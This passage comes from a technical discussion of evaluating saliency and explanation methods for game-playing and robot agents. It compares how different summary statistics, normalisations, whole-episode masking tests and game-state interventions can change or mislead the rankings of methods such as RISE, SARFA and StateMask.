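The geometric mean needs positive scores. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), which compares optimisation programs, rules it out for scores that can be positive or negative, as the insertion scores of Huber and colleagues can. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) avoids this by replacing very small values with one billionth. But if a method scored zero in one of six games, replacing that zero with one thousandth instead of one billionth would make the geometric mean ten times higher, so the result would depend largely on an arbitrary constant.

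Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues popularized the interquartile mean in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They pool the training runs from all games, drop the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest. Comparisons of explanation methods usually have one agent and one score per game, so dropping a score means dropping a whole game.

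### RISE against a random map

Huber and colleagues measured insertion scores on the advantage, using random noise as the fill. Their scores show how much a single game can matter. The table lists three methods' scores in each game, minus the random map's score in that game, and then several summaries. The LIME version used here groups pixels with SLIC.

| | RISE | LIME | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
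| Pac-Man | +0.21 | −0.14 | +0.19 |
| Breakout | +1.61 | +0.71 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Space Invaders | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Mean | +0.385 | +0.095 | −0.16 |
| Mean without Breakout | −0.02 | −0.11 | +0.04 |
| Median | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Minimum | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.76 |
| Games above the random map | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

RISE beats the random map by 0.385 on average but loses to it in two of the four games. Breakout contributes about 0.40 to that average, and the other three games together contribute −0.02. With four games, the interquartile mean is the mean of the middle two scores, so it equals the median, 0.08.

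A simple way to find such a game is to leave out one game at a time and recalculate. RISE's mean lead rises to 0.44 without Pac-Man, 0.53 without Frostbite and 0.59 without Space Invaders. Without Breakout it falls to about −0.02. Leaving out Breakout also moves noise sensitivity from the sixth-best mean of the seven variants in the study to the best.

The same check can also show that a ranking is stable. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combines seven tests of language models into one score. Leaving out any one test hardly changed the ranking. The rank correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.986, where 1 means an identical order.

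Breakout determines the average for RISE largely because its scores cover the widest range. The advantage is in units of expected future reward. Huber and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the smallest possible reward was 1 in every game, but the agents' estimates still vary over very different ranges. Under the random map, the scores of single states had a standard deviation of 5.8 in Breakout and 1.0 in Pac-Man. Dividing RISE's lead in each game by this standard deviation gives 0.21 in Pac-Man, 0.28 in Breakout, −0.04 in Frostbite and −0.05 in Space Invaders. Breakout's lead was almost eight times Pac-Man's before the division and is only a third larger after it. The mean without Breakout changes from negative to slightly positive, at 0.04, so even its sign depends on the units.

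A higher mean can also go with less consistent results. With black as the fill, RISE beats the random map in all four games, by between 0.08 and 0.22, and its mean lead is 0.135. Its mean lead is higher with noise as the fill, even though it then loses to the random map in half the games. Comparing only the two means would therefore make RISE look better under noise.

Average rank avoids the problem of units because it uses only the order within each game. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses it to combine image tasks with different scoring systems. On the per-game scores here, if the random map is ranked alongside the seven variants, it has the best average rank, 2.75 out of 8. RISE is second with 3.25, although its mean is the highest. The random map comes first in Frostbite and Space Invaders by only 0.02, but average rank ignores the size of the lead.

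Ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. Without the random map, RISE has an average rank of 2.75 and LIME with SLIC has 2.875. Suppose the researchers had added a second version of SARFA with the same scores as the first. It would do worse than both RISE and LIME in three games, but in Space Invaders it would finish between them and push RISE from seventh place to eighth. RISE's average rank would become 3.0 while LIME's stayed at 2.875, so LIME would overtake RISE without any change in either method's scores. *fev-bench* (2025), a set of forecasting tests, mentions both problems for win rate, the share of comparisons that a method wins. Win rate ignores the size of differences, and it changes when new models are added.

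### SARFA's average resembles none of its games

Action agreement has the same unit in every game, but its average may still not represent the individual games. In the VisionMask comparison by Zuo and colleagues, SARFA's six agreement rates were 16.9, 27.9, 42.4, 44.8, 76.1 and 97.6%.

| Summary | SARFA's agreement, % |
|---|---|
| Mean | 51.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 47.8 |
| Median | 43.6 |
| Geometric mean | 43.4 |
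| Harmonic mean | 36.5 |
| Minimum | 16.9 |

No game scores close to the mean of 51%. The nearest is Seaquest, six points below the mean, and the lowest score above it is VizDoom's 76.1%. The four games with PPO agents average 33%, and the two with DQN agents average 87%. The overall mean therefore depends on how many games of each kind are in the sample. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise it to 60%.

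The interquartile mean can be calculated in two ways here, because a quarter of six games is one and a half. Dropping one game at each end gives 47.8%. Dropping one and a half, by counting Enduro and VizDoom at half weight, gives 46.4%. Both versions leave out Super Mario Bros, the game in which SARFA failed most clearly. If its agreement there had been 0% instead of 16.9%, the median and both interquartile means would not change, and the mean would fall by less than three points. Only the minimum, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean would clearly show the failure.

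Insensitivity to extreme scores is useful when they are accidents, such as a single lucky training run, but less useful when they come from a game in which the method reliably fails. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the interquartile mean for game-playing agents in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their 26 Atari games, with several training runs each, nearly all the runs in Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull fell in the top quarter of scores, and nearly all in Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway fell in the bottom quarter. The interquartile mean therefore removed almost all the runs from these six games, and an improvement in one of the bottom three would not have raised it.

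Studies of other learning methods show the same effect with failed training runs. In *SUN* (2026), which is about making agents explore, one version of the method ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. It collapsed in some runs of the two hardest mazes. The interquartile mean drops those runs, while the median still includes them, probably because it uses each task's average over all its runs. In *R2R2* (2026), the method improves the mean more than the interquartile mean. The paper concludes from this gap that the benefit comes mainly from preventing catastrophic failures, which neither number would show alone.

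A performance profile keeps all the scores. The table shows parts of the profiles for SARFA and LIME, giving the number of games, out of six, in which agreement is above each threshold.

| Method | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% | Above 80% | Above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

LIME is ahead until the threshold is very high, and then SARFA is ahead because of Highway. The profile doesn't show which game is responsible, so someone who wants to explain a Highway agent still has to look up the score for that game.

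### Putting games on a common scale

Researchers often try to make scores comparable before they average them. The usual formula is:

normalised score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

A method gets 0 if it does no better than random and 1 if it matches the reference. When the scores are points won by a game-playing agent, the random baseline is an agent that presses buttons at random and the reference is a human player.

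Normalising scores puts every game in the same unit but does not give every game the same influence on the mean. Four earlier agents that Lim and colleagues examined had an average normalised score of 6.35 in Boxing and 0.014 in Seaquest, so a 1% improvement in Boxing would raise the overall mean more than quadrupling the Seaquest score. The agent DIAMOND had the highest mean of the published agents they compared, 1.46, which suggests that it plays better than humans, but it scored worst of them on the 13 games that are harder for such agents. Its mean on those games was 21 times lower than on the other 13, which works out at roughly 0.13 compared with 2.8.

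Lim and colleagues propose averaging each half separately and taking the harmonic mean of the two averages, so that a high score in one half cannot make up for a very low score in the other. They don't take the harmonic mean over all 26 games because some scores are zero or negative. Their summary depends on how they divide the games, which they based on earlier agents' results. It also favours the agent introduced in the same paper, which is second to DIAMOND on the ordinary mean. But the gap between the two halves exists whichever summary is used.

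For explanation methods, choosing the reference is harder because there is no human score. One option is to use the best method tested in each game. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, similarly sets the worst rival method in each task to 0 and the best to 1. The table shows what happens to the advantage scores with noise fill when the random map is set to 0 and the best of the seven variants to 1.

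| Game | SARFA minus random | Best variant minus random | SARFA's normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | −0.52 | +0.21 | −2.5 |
| Breakout | −0.16 | +1.61 | −0.1 |
| Frostbite | −0.20 | −0.02 | +10 |
| Space Invaders | −0.10 | −0.02 | +5 |

SARFA did worse than the random map in all four games, but its mean normalised score is +3.1, apparently three times as good as the best method. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, even the best variant scored slightly below the random map, so the denominator of the normalised score is small and negative. Dividing by it reverses the score's sign and inflates its size, as happened when Huber and colleagues rescaled their Pac-Man curves. Rounding alone makes the result unreliable, because the scores are published to two decimal places and the true value of the normalised score of 10 could be anywhere between about 7 and 20.

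Action agreement avoids the negative denominator because showing the agent the whole screen gives 100% agreement, so the formula becomes (agreement − random) / (100 − random). If a random map agreed in 14% of states in Super Mario Bros and 20% in Highway, SARFA would score 0.03 and 0.97 respectively. In a driving game where the random map agrees in 80% of states, an agreement of 90% becomes 0.5. The denominator can still be small. If the random map agreed in 98% of states, each percentage point would change the normalised score by 0.5. Such a game is of little use for comparing methods, and normalising would turn small differences between them into large ones.

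Dividing by a rival's score without subtracting anything can make the ranking depend on which method is the reference. Suppose method A scores 10 in one game and 40 in another, and method B scores 20 in both. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so B averages 1.25 against A's 1. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A averages 1.25 against B's 1. The geometric mean gives a tie both times. This is one reason Nematallah warns against averaging ratios arithmetically and *fev-bench* uses the geometric mean for relative errors, which it limits to between 0.01 and 100.

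### How pooling can reverse a ranking

If one method beats another in every game, it also has the higher mean, median, interquartile mean and minimum. VisionMask, for example, leads on all four because it had the highest agreement in all six games. But the ranking can reverse if researchers pool the states from all games instead of scoring each game separately. In this invented example, method A has higher agreement than method B in both games.

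| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy game | 90% of 100 states | 85% of 900 states |
| Hard game | 50% of 900 states | 40% of 100 states |
| Mean of the two games | 70% | 62.5% |
| All states pooled | 54% | 80.5% |

Pooling puts B far ahead because most of B's states came from the easy game. This is Simpson's paradox, which requires the two methods to be scored on different mixes of states. The mixes can differ if researchers discard the states in which a slow method ran out of time, or if they combine results from different papers.

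When both methods are tested on the same states, pooling the states cannot reverse a ranking that holds in every game. But if each method wins some games, pooling can produce a different ranking from averaging the per-game scores. Suppose A scores 80% and B 78% on a game with 900 states, and A scores 40% and B 55% on a game with 100 states. Pooling puts A ahead, 76% to 75.7%, while averaging the two games puts B ahead, 66.5% to 60%. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same number of states in every game.

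The same question arises with variants of a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games and first averages scores across the modifications within each game, so that a game with many modifications does not count for more. But someone who will use a method mostly on one game may want that game to count more. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* gives each group of problems equal weight and allows other weights for other purposes, but requires researchers to state the weighting rule before interpreting any ranking.

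### One number or the worst game?

A single number is hard to avoid when there are many methods. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 4,507 language models on 24 tasks. That is more than 100,000 scores, too many for anyone to rank the models by reading the table. A developer who needs one default explanation method for a tool that will serve many agents can also reasonably choose by average score, if good results in some games can make up for bad ones in others.

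A single number also makes it harder to quote only the convenient games. A supporter of SARFA could mention only its 97.6% in Highway, and a critic only its 16.9% in Super Mario Bros. *SACHI* gives this kind of selective quoting as a reason for reporting summaries. A summary helps only if researchers choose it before they see the scores. In the comparison with the random map, RISE has the best mean, noise sensitivity has the best mean without Breakout, LIME with SLIC has the least bad minimum and the random map has the best average rank, so someone who chose the summary afterwards could defend any of the four as the winner. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) adds that which learning algorithm appears best also depends on the data and on how much tuning the researchers allow.

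The choice of summary can also influence what designers optimise. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training for it to rank first, assuming it then scored perfectly on those tasks. The typical model among the 4,507 would need 13 of the 24 tasks under the mean and 22 under mean win rate. Winning on average rank would similarly require success in many games, while large gains in a few can be enough to win on the mean. The drawback of win rate and average rank is again that a method's result depends on its rivals. Partly for that reason, HELM, a collection of tests for language models, switched from mean win rate to the mean score in its 2025 version, HELM Capabilities.

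The argument for reporting the worst game's score applies to someone investigating why one agent made one decision. That person relies on a single explanation, and success in other games does not make it more accurate. In Highway, SARFA would be a better choice than RISE on agreement, although RISE's mean over the six games is 87% and SARFA's is 51%. In Super Mario Bros, SARFA's masks preserve the agent's action far less often than its 51% mean suggests. Users whose game is in the table should go by that game's score. For other users, the minimum at least shows how badly the method has failed so far.

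However, the minimum is a poor way to rank methods. It rests on one score, which may be low because of the fill or a weak agent, and it ignores any improvement elsewhere. Adding games can lower it but never raise it, so a method tested in four games will tend to look safer than an equally good one tested in twenty. The optimality gap, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend alongside the interquartile mean, is a compromise. It is the average shortfall below a target, with scores above the target counted as zero shortfall. With a target of 90% agreement, which has to be justified, SARFA's gap is 40 points and LIME's is 8. SARFA's success in Highway cannot offset its failures, and no single game determines the result.

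Sometimes the choice of summary hardly matters. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how language models handle long texts, compared arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of three scores for 26 models. The rankings were almost identical, with no model moving more than three places. The choice is more likely to matter in comparisons of explanation methods, because they cover few games and the scores vary widely.

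Some researchers already report several summaries together. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares its game-playing agent with a scaled-up version of an earlier one. It reports a 34% higher interquartile mean, better results in 19 of 26 games, a performance profile and the full per-game scores. The count shows that the agent did not do better in every game.

| What someone wants to know | What to look at |
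|---|---|
| Which method should be the default, if gains in one game can offset losses in another? | Mean, with all games on a common scale |
| What is a typical result, apart from the best and worst games? | Median or interquartile mean |
| By what factor does one method beat another? | Geometric mean of the ratios, if all scores are positive |
| Does the method usually beat these particular rivals? | Average rank |
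| How often does it do better than a random map? | Share of games above the random baseline |
| How often does it reach a required standard? | Performance profile |
| How badly has it failed? | Minimum |
| Does the conclusion depend on one game? | Mean with each game left out in turn |
| Does it work in this particular game? | The score for that game |

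## Tests in which the agent plays on with part of the screen hidden

Most of the scores behind those summaries come from states that the researchers recorded during normal play. The next screen in the test is always the next one in the recording, whatever the agent would do on a masked screen, so a wrong action has no consequences.

In a whole-episode test, the agent chooses each action from a partly masked screen. The game responds, the tester masks the new screen, and this continues until the episode ends. If the agent moves the paddle the wrong way in Breakout, the paddle starts the next step in the wrong place. After a few such mistakes, the agent may be in situations that never came up in normal play. Testers usually report the points scored or the share of games won.

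### How small disagreements add up

Suppose the agent's action on the masked screen matches its original action 98% of the time, independently at each step. The chance of 100 matching steps in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. An Atari agent that chooses an action every fourth frame takes 100 steps in less than seven seconds of play.

The same calculation can be applied to VisionMask, which Zuo and colleagues tested on recorded states. Its 99.6% agreement in Seaquest would give a 67% chance of matching for 100 steps in a row. The chance would be 1.5% in Super Mario Bros, where agreement was 95.9%, and about two in a million in VizDoom, where it was 87.8%. Fairly similar agreement rates can therefore give very different chances of matching throughout an episode.

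The final score may fall much less or much more than this suggests, because some steps matter more than others. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) give an example from Pong in *StateMask*. The agent can move its paddle at random for a few steps without harm while the ball is heading towards the opponent, but a random move probably loses the point when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

Suppose 10 of 100 steps in Pong decide whether the agent returns the ball and the other 90 make no difference. With 98% agreement, the agent takes a different action on about two steps in 100. Its score does not change if these are always among the 90 harmless steps. But if they are always among the 10 important ones, the agent agrees on only 80% of those and has about an 11% chance of getting all 10 right. Action agreement is 98% in both cases, so only letting the agent play would show the difference.

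### Playing with the attention mask inverted

*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) reports a whole-episode test in six Atari games. Each agent's network has a built-in mask. The network turns the screen into a grid of features, and the mask gives each position in the grid a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the features by these numbers before it chooses an action. The agent learns the mask during training, and people can look at it to see which areas the agent relies on. A second mask does the same for the agent's estimate of the state value.

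To test the action mask, the researchers replaced every number m in it with 1 − m, so that the agent received mostly what it would normally suppress. The agent then played 100 episodes of each game. The table gives mean scores for the version with both masks. The last column is (normal − inverted) / (normal − random play).

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random play | Published fall, % | Fall relative to random play, % |
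|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 | 96.3 | 101.1 |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 | 99.1 | 85.6 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

The raw falls in points are a poor guide to which mask mattered most. The agent lost 25,607 points in Beamrider and only 638 in Breakout, yet it kept about 7% of its score in Beamrider and almost nothing in Breakout. A raw fall depends on how many points the game awards and how well the agent played to begin with. A second Seaquest agent, with only the action mask, never learned to surface for oxygen and scored 2,784 points. Inverting its mask lowered its score by 2,626 points, compared with 6,421 for the better agent, but the percentage falls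 were almost the same (94.3% and 95.8%).

Percentage falls can mislead when scores have no meaningful zero. Fishing Derby scores can be negative, and a fall from 34.3 to −74.7 would ordinarily be 318%. The published 99.1% matches a calculation that first shifts both scores upwards until the inverted one equals 1. With that method, even a 20-point fall would be 95%. Fishing Derby has the second-largest published fall of the six games, but the smallest when falls are measured against random play.

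Inverting the mask tests necessity, meaning whether the agent can do without the parts that the mask emphasizes. It could not in any of the six games, although in Beamrider it still scored almost six times as much as random play. But the test has no control. A mask close to 0.9 everywhere would single out no region, yet inverting it would shrink every feature to a ninth of its usual strength, and the agent might well play badly too. Shuffling the mask's values across the grid would have helped rule this out.

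The test also doesn't show whether the emphasized parts are sufficient on their own. The normal scores don't settle this, even though the agent always plays through its mask, because positions with a value of 0.2 or 0.3 still pass on some information. To test sufficiency, the researchers would have had to set the low values to zero and let the agent play with only what was left.

### Necessary inputs that are not sufficient

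Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, tested both properties on a simulated robot arm rather than a video game. The controller receives four inputs: a camera view of the scene, a camera view from the wrist, the arm's position, and a written instruction. Kim and Park took one successful run of each of 30 tasks and split it into three to six phases, based on changes in the arm's movement. They called one input during one phase a block, so each run had 12 to 24 blocks.

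Each hidden block of input was replaced with an average image, an average arm position or an empty instruction. The robot then did the whole task again from the same starting point and had to cope with the consequences of its changed actions. The blocks were ranked by restoring them one at a time in 128 random orders and averaging how much each one raised the success rate. This average estimates the block's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a team.

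They then ran two tests with the top one to five blocks. The deletion test hides those blocks and measures how much success the robot loses. A larger area is therefore better, unlike in the deletion scores for saliency maps. The insertion test keeps only those blocks and measures how much success returns. The table gives the areas with 95% confidence intervals.

| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion area | Insertion area |
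|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 (0.746–0.861) | 0.104 (0.050–0.163) |
| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 (0.743–0.846) | 0.082 (0.035–0.144) |
| Loss of success when one block is hidden | 0.780 (0.697–0.851) | 0.017 (0.002–0.035) |
| Immediate change in the robot's action | 0.670 (0.548–0.777) | 0.030 (0.002–0.062) |
| Random order | 0.278 (0.228–0.325) | 0.005 (0.001–0.009) |

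Hiding a few of the top-ranked blocks usually made the robot fail, but keeping only those few rarely let it succeed. Success was rare partly because the insertion test hides so many blocks. In a run with 20 blocks, it hides at least 15, so the robot lacks most of its information for most of the task. The low score does not show how many blocks would have been enough.

The method in the fourth row comes closest to a test on recorded states, because it ranks blocks by how much they change the robot's next action. It does clearly worse than IMPACT-VLA on both tests. Evidently, some inputs change the next action a lot without affecting the outcome, or affect the outcome while barely changing the next action.

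Hiding one block at a time works about as well as IMPACT-VLA for deletion but much less well for insertion. A likely reason is that two cameras can show the same object. Hiding the object in only one view then does little harm, so the blocks that show it rank low in both views, even though the robot needs to see it in one of them.

Kim and Park also found that a robot can succeed without repeating its original movements. They studied 29 pairs of blocks in which a later input seemed able to make up for an earlier one. Hiding the earlier block pushed the arm off its original path, and the later one helped the robot complete the task anyway in 81.3% of cases. In 62.5%, it did so without bringing the arm back to that path. A test that only compared movements would have counted these as failures.

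Both areas appear only as averages over the 30 tasks. The intervals describe uncertainty about those averages, and their width implies that scores for single tasks typically differed from the average by about 0.16. For insertion, this is more than the average itself. Since the insertion area can hardly be negative, many tasks probably scored close to zero and a few scored much higher. Knowing which tasks scored high would show where a handful of inputs is nearly enough.

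### Randomising the steps that an explanation calls critical

Some methods explain a whole episode by identifying the steps that mattered most for the result, without saying what on the screen mattered. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the final reward from an episode's states and actions, and derives each step's importance from that model. StateMask instead trains a second network to select the steps at which the agent must act at random rather than follow its own policy. The network learns to keep the final reward as close as possible to its usual level, so the steps at which the agent still follows its policy should be the critical ones.

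To test such a ranking, the researchers take the most critical steps of a recorded episode and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the episode up to that run, make the agent act at random until the run ends, and then let it finish the game normally. Cheng and colleagues score the result as follows:

fidelity = log(change in reward / largest possible change) − log(length of run / length of episode)

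For example, if randomising 10% of an episode changes the reward by half the maximum possible amount, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.1), or about 1.6. Randomising 2% and changing the reward by a tenth of the maximum gives the same score. Guo and colleagues reverse the sign of this formula, so lower scores are better in their paper.

Falls in win rate are easier to interpret. Guo and colleagues used each explanation method to pick 30 steps that were often critical in games the agent had won, then made the agent act at random on those steps. In Pong, this cut the win rate by 65.5 percentage points with EDGE's steps and by 30.3 with the next-best method's. EDGE's lead was much smaller in two games between simulated humanoid robots, You-Shall-Not-Pass (35.1 points against 33.9) and Kick-And-Defend (43.5 against 41.2). These two leads may be due to chance, since the standard deviations over three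 repetitions were between 2 and 6 points.

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test in more games, randomising 10% of the steps. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell in the eight games that end in a win or a loss. "State value" ranks steps by how much reward the agent expects, and "action gap" by how much better its best action is than the average one.

| Game | EDGE | State value | Action gap | StateMask |
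|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10.5 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.3 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 17.2 |
| Breakthrough | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |

StateMask ranks first in every game, but its lead over the next-best method ranges from almost nothing in Kick-And-Defend to 70 points in Breakthrough, a board game in which players race to the far side. The order of the other methods also varies by game, with EDGE second in Pong and Connect 4 and last in the other six.

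EDGE also did far worse in the two humanoid games here than in its own paper, with drops of 2.6 and 10.5 points instead of 35.1 and 43.5. Its result in Pong was about the same. The two tests randomised different numbers of steps, which may explain some of the gap.

Neither paper reports how much performance drops when the steps are picked at random, so it is hard to say how much of each drop is due to the explanation. In StarCraft II, when Cheng and colleagues randomised the agent's actions on 20% of the steps, the win rate dropped by more than 90 points for all four methods. At 30%, it dropped by exactly 97 points for all four. Random actions on that many steps would probably lose the game whichever steps were chosen.

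Cheng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the agent follows its own policy only at the critical steps and acts at random elsewhere, to see whether those steps are enough for it to do well. The reward changed by 0.0% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 0.9% in Pong, 11.0% in Breakthrough and 15.0% in the card game DouDizhu.

These percentages mean little without the share of steps that were random, which the researchers do not list beside them. A network that never made the agent act at random would get a perfect 0%. The training includes a term that rewards the network for randomising more steps, but its weight was zero in five of the ten games, including CartPole.

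Later work has built on StateMask. For example, *RICE* (2024) uses it to find critical steps and then help agents whose training has stalled.

### Is the agent missing something, or just confused?

An agent may fail on masked screens because they look unfamiliar, not because it lacks information. This problem also affects single-state tests, but it is worse over a whole episode, where almost every screen is unfamiliar and each bad action leads to another unusual situation. It is also serious for inverted attention masks, because the agent trained only with the normal ones.

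For VisionMask, Zuo and colleagues chose to fill the hidden parts of the screen with the game's background, so that a hidden object disappears. In their comparison on Super Mario Bros, action agreement was 97.8% with the background, 97.6% with an average colour, 95.9% with black and 94.4% with blur. However, they report 95.9% for the same background setting elsewhere in the paper, so the background may have no advantage over black on this measure.

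A realistic fill can also mislead the agent. If a mask removes the ball in Breakout, the screen looks as it does just before a new ball comes into play, and the agent may press "fire" instead of moving the paddle. Over an episode, an object may also vanish and reappear as the mask changes from step to step, and an agent that receives several frames at once could mistake this for movement.

Another option is to try several fills and check whether the conclusions hold. Kim and Park repeated their ranking with grey, blur and noise as well as averages. Rank correlations between fills ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, and the top three blocks mostly stayed the same. They therefore trust the order of the blocks more than the size of the scores, which may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs.

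Hiding blocks in random order with the same fill gave a deletion area of 0.278, so unfamiliar inputs alone are unlikely to explain the 0.810. They could explain the low insertion scores, though, because a robot with most of its inputs replaced by averages might fail even if the remaining ones contained all it needed.

Retraining deals with the problem more directly. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the marked pixels from an image classifier's training images as well as its test images, then training a new model and measuring its performance. The new model is familiar with masked images, but it may have learned to use whatever was left. The result therefore shows how much useful information the marked pixels contain, not necessarily what the original model relied on.

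In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained game-playing agents with masks from the start. Their Q-Mask agent learns its masks while it learns to play and acts only on masked input. Their R-Mask agent acts on the full input and learns masks that predict its rewards. In Gopher, Q-Mask scored 13.6 and R-Mask scored 14.5, a difference well within the variation between results. In Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask scored 19.8 and R-Mask scored 27.9, so the drop in score from playing on masked input again depended on the game.

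In Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask's mask values had shrunk to an average of about 0.0003, where 1 hides nothing. The agent still scored 19.8, possibly because it had learned to amplify the faint signal that got through. If so, a mask that seems to hide almost everything may hide much less from an agent that trained with it. Lu and colleagues give no action agreement for Q-Mask in either game. The agent has only ever acted on masked input, so it has no original full-screen behaviour to compare with.

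Tests of critical steps avoid strange pictures because the tester changes the agent's actions, not the screen. Random actions can still lead to positions that the agent never reached in training, but the game can produce those positions.

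## Interventions inside single games that show why a method fails there

An explanation method can score badly in a game because it marks the wrong pixels, because the agent reacts so erratically that no sensible explanation fits it, or because the test penalises a good map, for example by using an unsuitable fill. The score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible. To find out, researchers have to change something whose effect they can predict, then check whether the map and the agent respond as expected.

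Many of these experiments edit the game itself. For example, the researcher moves an enemy and the game draws the new screen. This avoids the strange pictures that result from masking the enemy with black pixels.

### What researchers had concluded from saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) began *Exploratory Not Explanatory* with a survey of how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour and made 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also gave a reason for its behaviour. Only three claims included a further experiment.

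Two of the three interventions came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who suspected that their agents had memorised what to do. They put an extra pellet next to a path that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent kept to the path without eating the pellet. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships.

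Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone could disprove this. They recommend a stricter form of claim, which states which objects are bright on the map, what situation the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour this leads to. An edit that preserves the situation should then leave the map much the same.

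They tested three claims of this form with *Toybox* (2019), a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers edit the game state. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar using A2C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities. They drew three kinds of map for each agent: plain gradients, noise sensitivity, and object saliency, which covers a whole object with the background colour and records how the agent's output changes.

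### Mirroring the wall in Breakout

Good Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The tunnel can be very bright on a saliency map, and many people have taken this as evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

If so, a tunnel on the other side should be bright too. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, first alone and then with the ball and paddle. The bright pattern around the tunnel did not persist in either case. When they slid the wall sideways, the tunnel dimmed as it moved left and brightened as it moved right. The brightness therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

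The experiment measured the maps but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at mirrored tunnels. However, a bright tunnel on a map is not enough to conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general.

### Changing the score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of paths, earns points for each new stretch and avoids five enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player, possibly because the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since the game unfolds the same way every time.

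The researchers edited the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers every few steps, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps. All four edits changed how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score changed over time almost as it did in normal play.

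The maps therefore correctly indicated that the score influenced the agent. But they looked much the same whether the agent was coping or failing, so they could not show how it used the score. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in points and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The p-values appear to have been calculated as if 1,000 neighbouring steps were independent, which would make them too small. Even the highest correlation, 0.27, accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

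The third claim was that the agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them. Enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. The researchers compared brightness with distance over 1,000 frames of normal play, then again after moving the enemies closer or farther away. If the claim is right, brightness and distance should be clearly negatively correlated in both cases.

| Enemy | Object saliency, normal play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Noise sensitivity, normal play | Noise sensitivity, enemy moved |
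|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(The paper prints −0.298 for enemy 2 under object saliency in normal play. With a p-value of 0.35 and 1,000 frames, this is almost certainly a misprint for −0.03.)

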